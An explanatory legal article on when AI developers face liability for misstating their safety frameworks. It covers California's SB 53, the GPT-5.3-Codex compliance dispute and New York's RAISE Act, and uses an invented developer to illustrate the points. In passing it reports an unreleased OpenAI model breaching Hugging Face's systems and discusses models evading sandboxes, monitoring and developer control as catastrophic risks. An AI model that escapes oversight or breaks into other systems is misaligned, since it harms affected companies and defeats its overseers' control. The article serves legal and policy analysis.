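# Liability for misrepresenting safety practices in published AI frameworks

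## What are AI safety frameworks, and when can a statement about them be false?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models, including which dangerous abilities it tests for, what protections it applies, and when it will hold a model back. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Companies wrote the earliest frameworks voluntarily, and even now few laws dictate what a developer must promise in them. But a company that publicly misdescribes its safety practices, or drops a practice it promised to keep, may be liable under laws that mostly predate AI. Liability depends largely on the kind of statement the company made, because some sentences in a framework are plainly true or false, while others could not be false whatever the company did.

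### What a framework contains

In December 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks then public. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine recurring elements, and most of the others are organized around one of them, the capability threshold. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm much easier to cause. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

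The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its paper *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how developers use thresholds. The developer tests whether a model has the dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. The forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company commit to a response before anyone has built a model that requires it.

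The rest of a framework supports that procedure by setting out how often the developer tests, how it guards the model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), what limits it puts on a released model, and who checks that all this happens. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covered safeguards on release, accountability and future updates. Only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development, so anyone who accuses a developer of breaking a promise to pause should first check that it made one. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

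Each framework also provides for its own revision, so a claim that a company broke its framework is a claim about the version in force on a particular day. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023. In October 2024, for example, it raised the amount of further training a model could accumulate before a new full assessment from three months' worth to six. An assessment after five months' worth would have broken the old version but complied with the new one. METR's online index, *Published company policies*, keeps the superseded versions.

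### How the documents spread

METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. Google DeepMind released its first version the same month, according to its policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, as Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: those five, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

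Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework." This can be separate from the framework the public knows. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and also uses it as its public summary under a European code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The same sentence can therefore have different legal consequences depending on which of a company's documents it appears in.

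Several developers have revised their frameworks this year. In April, Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework, and Meta replaced its original document with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of that framework dates back to 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability, called Critical. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met this threshold, and its *Path to Astra* describes the model as the first to do so.

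### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A framework applies to a company's advanced models in general, while a system card, or model card, describes one model at its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for instance, covers a single coding model. It reports that the model scored 90 percent on a public test of attacks on web applications, against 87 percent for its predecessor, and that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems with the rest. OpenAI also wrote that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable, though it had no definitive proof.

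Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. Each report must describe the safeguards in place, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic may redact sensitive passages but must disclose that it has done so. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does; METR reviewed a section of the February 2026 report.

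Titles don't reliably identify a document's type, and its contents are a better guide. Meta's report on one model, Muse Spark, is titled a "Safety & Preparedness Report", and OpenAI's "Model Reports" are transparency reports under SB 53. System cards contain many test results, which anyone with access to the company's logs could check. Frameworks contain more statements of policy and intention, and risk reports contain more judgments.

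### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a developer called Larkfield, which is invented. It has its headquarters in California, takes in $2 billion a year, and sells a chatbot to the public and to businesses. It began as a charity and now has outside shareholders. Its safety framework includes these four sentences:

- "We monitor every internal test run." (present fact)
- "We will not deploy a model above threshold T without safeguard S." (promise)
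- "We believe the remaining risk is low." (opinion)
- "Safety is at the core of all we do." (puffery)

A model crosses threshold T when it can help a novice make a known biological weapon. Safeguard S is a filter that blocks requests for such help and that outside testers have tried and failed to defeat.

The sentence about monitoring is the easiest to test. If Larkfield's software covered 80 percent of its test runs on the day it published the framework, the sentence was false that day, whether or not anyone at the company knew. "We monitor our internal test runs" would be harder to attack because it doesn't say "every." Gaps like this do occur. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools.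 A statement that was true when published can also become false if Larkfield stops monitoring some runs and leaves the page up. Even a literally true statement can mislead. If Larkfield records every run but nobody looks at the recordings, a reader who took "monitor" to mean that somebody was watching has a fair complaint.

The promise about safeguard S is different because on the day of publication there is no conduct to compare it with. Suppose that a year later Larkfield releases a model above threshold T without the filter. It has broken its promise, but it did not necessarily lie. If the managers meant what they wrote and changed their minds when a rival launched first, the promise was an honest statement of a plan they later abandoned. If they had already scheduled a release without the filter when they published the framework, the statement was false from the start, because a person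 who makes a promise also conveys an intention to keep it. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors had told investors that borrowed money would go into developing the business, when they wanted it to pay off pressing debts. The court held them liable for deceit because they had misstated their intention, and an intention is a fact. American courts call this kind of deceit promissory fraud.

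The breach alone is weak evidence of such a lie, since honest people also fail to do what they planned. The evidence is stronger if the breach came soon after the promise, if the budget had no money for building the filter, or if managers joked about it in emails. A broken promise that was sincere when made can still create liability under rules that enforce promises, such as contract law, or that require a company to follow its published framework, as SB 53 does.

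Real promises are seldom as precise as Larkfield's. OpenAI commits, as METR quotes it, to hold back High-capability models until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. In its risk reports, Anthropic commits to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes, or to track and report noteworthy departures. Under that wording, Anthropic may breach the commitment if it conceals a departure, but not if it reports one. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments". xAI's wording may be the loosest in METR's collection. It refers to procedures that the company "may utilize", so it is hard to see how xAI could breach it.

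Larkfield's opinion about the remaining risk can be false in the narrow sense that Larkfield does not hold it. If the safety team has told the chief executive that the risk is high, and the chief executive agrees, then "we believe" is untrue. An opinion that the company does hold can still mislead through the facts it implies. Readers will assume that a developer with sole access to its own model has tested it before calling the risk low. If Larkfield ran no tests, or left out the alarming ones, it has misled readers about the basis for its opinion. A sincere and reasonably grounded opinion does not become a false statement because events prove it wrong, even disastrously. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) states an opinion of this type when it says that the company's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels". Because acceptability can't be measured,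 a challenger would do better to dispute the evaluations on which Meta based the judgment.

Larkfield's last sentence, "We build for safety at every step", is probably puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A court could not test whether it is false, and courts do not hold companies liable for puffery. The same sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and in the document OpenAI wrote a year later to satisfy SB 53. The boundary is not sharp, though. Google DeepMind writes that its models undergo "rigorous evaluations". "Rigorous" is vague, but the statement would be false if the company ran no evaluations at all. Context can also give a vague phrase a more definite meaning, for instance if Larkfield printed its line about safety directly above a list of specific tests.

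### What else a claimant has to show

A false sentence alone does not make Larkfield liable. The bodies of law that might apply differ on several further points, so a case that fails under one may succeed under another. The monitoring sentence, with its 80 percent figure, can again serve as an example.

Who may sue depends on the law. A hospital that bought the chatbot, a shareholder, and a stranger injured by someone who misused the model have different connections to Larkfield, and a law that protects one of them may not protect the others. Some laws leave enforcement to a public official, who can act without having suffered a loss.

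The statement usually has to be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person the law protects. The gap in monitoring might matter a lot to a hospital worried about security but hardly at all to someone who uses the chatbot for recipes. For a shareholder, the issue is whether the gap would have mattered to the decision to buy or sell.

Liability also depends on Larkfield's state of mind. Under some rules, an innocent mistake is enough. Others require carelessness, and the most demanding require that the company knew the sentence was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. The difference matters a lot in practice, because the person who writes a framework may not know that an engineering team has left a fifth of the runs uncovered.

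Reliance means that somebody acted, or held back from acting, because of the statement. The hospital can show reliance if its purchasing committee read the framework and chose Larkfield over a competitor because of it. Most users of a chatbot have never opened the developer's safety framework, so a rule that requires each of them to prove reliance excludes most of them. Harm is a separate question, because the hospital may have relied on the sentence and still suffered no loss if the unmonitored runs caused no trouble and the product was worth its price.

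The remedy is what a court or regulator can order once a claim succeeds: compensation, a refund, a fine paid to the state, or an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A refund to a subscriber who pays Larkfield $20 a month would not cover an hour of a lawyer's time. A regulator's order to monitor every run, and to let an outsider verify this for years, would make Larkfield's sentence true and cost the company far more than the refund.

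## What does California's SB 53 forbid developers to say?

SB 53 is the most direct route to liability for a false safety claim because California's legislature wrote it with safety frameworks in mind. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. The duty to follow the framework covers conduct that a ban on false statements would miss, such as when a large developer ignores its framework but openly says so.

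### The duty to publish a framework and follow it

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, implement it, "comply with" it and post it prominently on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

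The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of these topics but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Larkfield would probably satisfy the item on outside assessment by writing that it invites outside testers when it sees a need for them.

No law made Larkfield promise safeguard S, but SB 53 requires the company to "comply with" its own frontier AI framework. Once the promise is in the framework, releasing a model above threshold T without the filter violates the statute. It doesn't matter whether the managers meant the promise when they wrote it, so the state doesn't need the budget records and joking emails that would help prove promissory fraud.

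Larkfield could still lawfully drop safeguard S before releasing the model. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. The text is unclear on whether a change takes effect when the company decides on it or when it publishes it. Suppose Larkfield releases the model on March 1, and on March 25 publishes a framework that it says it adopted on February 27. For more than three weeks, anyone comparing the release with the public framework would have seen a breach.

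Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. For smaller developers, the report mainly describes the product, including its release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It can include this information in a system card. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

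### False and misleading statements

Subdivision (e) of the same section prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about whether it has put its frontier AI framework into practice and followed it.

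The text doesn't limit these bans to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or interview could violate them. The state also doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

The subject matter is much narrower. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), summarizes the definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular behavior by the model:

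- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A lie about how well a chatbot protects teenagers falls outside this definition. Larkfield's sentence about monitoring every test run falls within it if the monitoring is meant to catch models that try to escape control. The model must also be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a false description of a smaller model would not violate this part of the law.

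The statute doesn't define "materially." Because the law doesn't center on buyers or investors, a court would presumably ask whether the statement would matter to the officials and members of the public the disclosures are meant to inform. A gap covering a fifth of Larkfield's test runs probably would matter to them, but a wrong date for one test probably wouldn't.

Subdivision (e) exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." Both conditions have to hold. If the Larkfield employee who wrote the monitoring sentence asked the engineering team, saw a report showing full coverage, and had no reason to doubt it, the exception would probably apply even though the report was wrong. If the employee honestly assumed that coverage was complete and never asked, the statement was in good faith but hardly reasonable. In effect, carelessness is enough for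 liability, and the state doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive.

It is less clear who has to prove good faith. Courts usually expect the party that invokes an exception to prove it, which would put the burden on Larkfield. However, the committee described the exception as clarifying what counts as a false or misleading statement, so Larkfield could argue that the state must disprove good faith as part of its case.

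The good-faith exception applies only to subdivision (e). A developer that sincerely misreads its framework and breaches it as a result has no good-faith defense to the breach, although a court could consider its sincerity when judging how severe the violation was.

### Who can face a penalty

SB 53's penalties cover fewer companies than its duties. The penalty provision, section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, names only large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

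| Rule | Who must obey it | Who can be fined under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| No false statements about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
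| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

A startup with a very large model and $200 million in revenue would therefore break the law by lying about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for such a company. To penalize it, the state would need another statute, such as the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers any "unlawful" business practice.

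Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though a hospital that bought Larkfield's chatbot, a shareholder or a watchdog group can send the Attorney General evidence. Employees who send evidence have some protection under SB 53's whistleblower rules. The penalty section provides only for money and does not authorize an order requiring Larkfield to install the missing filter.

### What lawmakers changed before passage

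SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then focused SB 53 on disclosure, drawing on the report of a working group that Newsom had convened.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 as well. The version in the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), banned false statements about catastrophic risk with no exception for good faith. It required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail" and to publish their risk assessments of models used internally. The committee proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their protocols.

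By September, the bill no longer required audits. Developers were to send confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they had to describe their approach rather than provide specific detail. The September analysis also records the new good-faith exception, a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some web pages still give the $10 million figure, which never became law.

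Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. In the July summary, a developer had to write, implement and publish its protocol. The explicit duty to comply with the protocol and the separate ban on false statements about compliance appear only in the September version. The threshold for a catastrophic risk also fell from more than 100 casualties to more than 50. Lawmakers removed the auditors who would have checked compliance, but they made noncompliance a clearer violation.

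### What a violation costs

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic's securities filing reportedly gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $62,500 a minute. At that rate, revenue would cover the maximum penalty in 16 minutes and the abandoned $10 million maximum in 2 hours and 40 minutes. Larkfield, with revenue of $2 billion a year, would need a little over four hours to take in $1 million, and a company just above the $500 million threshold would need less than a day.

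A single maximum fine is thus trivial for any company subject to it, so the law's deterrent effect depends on how a court counts violations. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework, but the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation.

Suppose Larkfield releases one model without safeguard S, leaves it on the market for 200 days, and states in its system card that it followed its framework. Counted most narrowly, there are two violations, the breach and the false statement, and the maximum penalty is $2 million. If each day without the safeguard is a separate violation, the breach alone could cost $200 million, a tenth of Larkfield's annual revenue. Counting a violation for every user with access to the model would produce a penalty too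 large for any court to impose.

Larkfield would point out that legislatures often write daily penalties into the law when they want them, and that this one did not. The Attorney General could reply that "comply with" describes a continuing duty, so each day of noncompliance is a new failure. Counting one violation per model release seems the easiest approach to defend because the framework and the transparency report both work release by release. It would also keep the total penalty low, since ten releases in breach would cost Anthropic at most 2 hours and 40 minutes of revenue.

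### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on February 5, 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI rejected the allegation and said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

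The argument was about the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the risks and safeguards for each capability threshold. That row lists two risks. People might use the model to automate and scale up cyberattacks. Or the model itself might get past OpenAI's technical controls, such as the sandbox that isolates it or the software that monitors it, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The passage on this second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability." OpenAI defines that capability as carrying out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

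The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for "large-scale internal deployment." It does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project argued that the misalignment safeguards were mandatory because GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI read the condition in the risk column as applying to the safeguards too, so that a model would need them only if it combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

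OpenAI had given its reading of the framework in the system card it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability required the safeguards, regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning more explicit in later versions.

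A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk. Protections against misalignment clearly address the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls, and the framework describes that danger as arising together with autonomy. Without that danger, there is no reason for the safeguard.

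But the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. A row in this table applies when a model crosses the capability threshold, and the safeguards column uses the word "require." That column also includes conditions, such as requiring safeguards against misuse only "for external deployment," so a drafter who wanted a condition about autonomy could have added it there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from before the dispute, also said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

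Another table in the framework has an entry for long-range autonomy, which provides for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. Read literally, this would apply to GPT-5.3-Codex on two grounds, because OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology. It would have applied to earlier models in the GPT-5 series for the same reason. OpenAI could answer that the entry concerns only models with long-range autonomy, and that the report is only a "potential response," according to the column heading.

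### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defense depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove it, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

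OpenAI's system card contains evidence for both sides. In simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through many-step operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular, which called for planning and recovery from errors.

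OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for long-range autonomy it relied on the absence of evidence. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have struggled to avoid the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

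In the system card, OpenAI comes close to conceding that the safeguards were not in place. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but reviewed the activity after the fact rather than stopping it in progress. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment, though it did suggest a low propensity for misalignment.

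### How the statute would apply

The Attorney General would first have to establish that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework in February. OpenAI had not yet published the separate document that now serves as one, and in its reply in Nolan's article, it disputed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework but did not deny that it was binding. Denying this would also be risky, because unless OpenAI could point to another document on its website that satisfied SB 53, it would be admitting that it had not published a framework, which is itself a violation.

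OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would clearly count as a large developer. The state would also need to show large-scale internal deployment, because the disputed safeguard concerns use inside the company rather than release to customers. OpenAI has described a large monitoring system that covers all internal use of Codex, its coding product, in standard configurations, which would help the state show this. The Attorney General might also have to prove that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, since the statute requires the framework to apply to frontier models.

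The main question would be what the framework required. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI drafted the framework. Courts also hesitate to punish a company under a rule whose meaning it could not have known, but that concern is weaker here because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have. If the court adopted the Midas Project's reading, the breach would be nearly proven, and OpenAI's sincerity would affect only the size of the penalty.

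A claim that OpenAI made a false statement would be weaker. Its assertion that it complied with SB 53 is a statement about compliance with its framework, so it would be false if the court found a breach. But OpenAI explained its interpretation and admitted the ambiguity in the system card, and it disclosed the limits of its monitoring, all of which is good evidence of good faith. The court would still have to decide whether the interpretation was reasonable. It could easily find the interpretation reasonable but wrong, which would make OpenAI liable for breaking its framework but not for saying it had complied.

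Some breaches of the framework would be much harder to prove than this one because the document is loosely written. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyzes which actions the document requires and which it only permits. The cybersecurity row is unusual because it names a capability, a type of deployment and a safeguard, which gave the Midas Project something specific to compare with OpenAI's conduct.

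Attorney General Rob Bonta has not publicly taken a side. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over a different event, the Hugging Face breach. He served a subpoena on the company in late September, and his office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. In November his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that it was suing OpenAI. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the law of public nuisance, not SB 53's penalty section.

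### Which document counts?

When a developer also has a separate safety policy, SB 53 requires it to follow its frontier AI framework. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its "voluntary safety policy." If Anthropic broke a commitment that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the penalty for failing to follow a frontier AI framework would probably not apply.

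SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic's voluntary policy misdescribed the protections around its model weights, the company could not defend itself on the grounds that the policy was voluntary. Putting voluntary promises in a separate document shields a company from liability for breaking them, but not for misstating what it is doing.

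OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on May 28, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework, which states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. The document omits the row that caused the February dispute. Its main commitment on safeguards is to apply "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A watchdog could not bring the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint in the same form against this text.

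A document's label may not determine whether it is a frontier AI framework under SB 53, though. The statute defines such a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how it governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that at least this appendix is part of the legal framework. OpenAI would answer that the statute refers to one framework per developer and leaves the developer to designate it.

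In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times since May, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The dispute concerned OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework defines three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, which has none. OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers and instead reported results under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

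In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it called its work on manipulation exploratory. It promised to document the results of its risk assessments in a report for each model, but it did not promise to include a tier number. These commitments are looser than Forlini suggests when he describes the framework as committing OpenAI to assign every new model a tier in each category.

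The Midas Project has a better argument under the statute's rules on transparency reports. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of the assessments it conducted under its framework, including the results. OpenAI could say it did this in substance for cyber offense. Its definition of Tier 3 closely follows the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and it had publicly classified Astra as Critical, so a reader could work out the tier. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent tracked category for loss of control. If OpenAI assessed that risk, it should have published a summary of the results. If it did not, it has to explain why its own framework lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates.

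Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The company once opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

New York has adopted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

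As amended, New York's act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish their safety practices, and lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million, three times California's maximum, for later ones. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from then on a false statement in Larkfield's framework could lead to penalties in both states.

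Federal law could preempt, or override, both statutes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft legislation that would override them.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding SB 53 would take a preemptive law from Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Companies have continued to treat SB 53 as binding. OpenAI was still asserting its compliance in September 2026, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation. A federal statute that overrode state rules aimed specifically at AI models would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it might leave in place the older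 laws against deception that apply to every business.

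## Can general consumer protection law reach safety claims?

California's main law against business deception, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), can apply to almost any false statement a company makes to the public, though it does not mention AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The UCL has no revenue threshold and is not limited to catastrophic risk, so it covers a startup that SB 53 cannot fine and a lie about teenagers that falls outside SB 53's definitions. California sued OpenAI under the UCL in November 2026.

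### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

A business violates the UCL if its conduct fits any one of the three adjectives, which lawyers call prongs.

The UCL prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a company that breaks almost any federal, state or local rule in the course of business also violates the UCL. If Larkfield breached SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguard S, it also violated the UCL. This can allow people to sue under the UCL when they have no right to sue under the original law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let bank customers use the UCL to enforce a federal disclosure statute, although Congress had repealed their right to sue under that statute. A hospital that lost money through Larkfield's breach might make the same argument about SB 53.

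"Unfair" is harder to define, and California's courts disagree about the test. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has written into law. The unfair prong suits a promise that Larkfield made sincerely and later broke, since the promise was not false when Larkfield published it.

"Fraudulent" has a much broader meaning under the UCL than in ordinary fraud cases. The state only has to show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertisements for sugary breakfast cereals, the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff did not have to prove actual deception, reliance or damage. Larkfield's claim to monitor every test run could therefore violate the UCL even if no customer had read it and the unmonitored fifth of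 the runs had caused no trouble. The state does not have to wait for a victim because the law is meant to stop deceptive practices early.

The state doesn't have to prove intent either, so an honest mistake can be "fraudulent." Larkfield might invoke the good-faith exception in SB 53. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that another statute clearly permits, and Larkfield could argue that SB 53 permits reasonable mistakes about catastrophic risk. But the exception applies to only one subdivision of SB 53, so it probably doesn't make such mistakes lawful for every other purpose.

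Courts judge a statement by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it. Puffery is still not actionable. A developer could also argue that the specialists who read safety frameworks notice qualifications that an ordinary shopper would miss.

### How $2,500 becomes $302 million

The maximum civil penalty under the UCL is $2,500 per violation. Only public officials can seek it, including the Attorney General, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so maximum UCL penalties exceed one such fine if a court counts more than 400 violations.

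Courts have counted far more violations than that. California alleged that the instructions and marketing for pelvic mesh implants sold by Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, concealed serious complications. In 2020 a San Diego judge ruled for the state. The judge counted individual communications, such as the instructions packed with the devices and the company's brochures, and set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum. The judge also added a separate penalty under a companion statute, California's False Advertising Law.

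| | Violations | Total at $1,250 each |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, trial court | 153,351 | $191,688,750 |
| False Advertising Law, trial court | 121,844 | $152,305,000 |
| Both laws, trial court | 275,195 | $343,993,750 |
| Both laws, after appeal | 241,630 | $302,037,500 |

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the Court of Appeal removed 33,565 violations for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had not proved what the staff said. It upheld the rest. It rejected the company's argument that surgeons already knew about the risks of mesh. A developer might make a similar argument about the experts who read its framework.

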